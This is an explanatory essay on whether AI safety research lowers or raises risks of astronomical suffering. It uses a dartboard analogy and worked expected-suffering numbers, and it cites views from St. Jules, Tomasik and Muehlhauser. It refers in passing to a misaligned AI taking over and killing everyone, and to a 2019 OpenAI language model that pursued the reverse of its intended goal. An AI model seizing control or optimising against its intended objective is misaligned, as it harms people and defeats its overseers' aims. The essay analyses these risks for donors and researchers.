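AI safety work may not serve every aim, even though hardly anyone wants a misaligned AI to take over. Michael St. Jules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, asks whether it might increase suffering. An AI that killed everyone and had no interest in minds might create very little suffering. Preventing such a takeover keeps open futures in which people or their AI systems create enormous numbers of minds, some of which could suffer terribly.

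One AI safety researcher, who declared a conflict of interest, answered by comparing AI development to throwing darts. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want. The rest of the board is AIs with goals close to ours but wrong in some terrible way, and a miss is an AI with random goals, which would probably cause no suffering. If developers would otherwise miss the board, helping them aim better could be dangerous. The researcher thinks they will hit it anyway, because everyone who builds an AI tries to make it do what they want, so better aim mostly brings them closer to the bullseye. St. Jules is not convinced, since an AI closer to our values might also create more minds or get into more conflicts.

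We can illustrate the disagreement with numbers. Suppose the terrible parts of the board cause 100 units of suffering, and the bullseye and a complete miss cause none. If safety research turns a 10% chance of a complete miss into a 9% chance of a bullseye and a 1% chance of a terrible result, it increases expected suffering by one unit. If it instead turns a 10% chance of a terrible result into a 10% chance of a bullseye, it reduces expected suffering by ten units.

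People who have thought about this for years remain unsure. Vinding cites Tomasik's estimate of a 52% chance that AGI under human control would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AGI. St. Jules quotes Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy, who usually finds that an AI-related project is nearly as likely to do harm as good, and so mostly funds work that builds knowledge and trains people. Another participant in the discussion admits that people with careers in AI safety, himself included, are probably biased towards thinking that it helps.

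Some research avoids most of this problem. Work on preventing an AI from pursuing the reverse of its intended goal, as an OpenAI language model did in 2019, makes a terrible near miss less likely without making anyone more eager to create new minds. Research on teaching an AI the full range of human values is riskier because it could turn complete misses into near misses. A donor who wants to reduce suffering therefore has reason to assess AI safety projects one by one instead of supporting the whole field.
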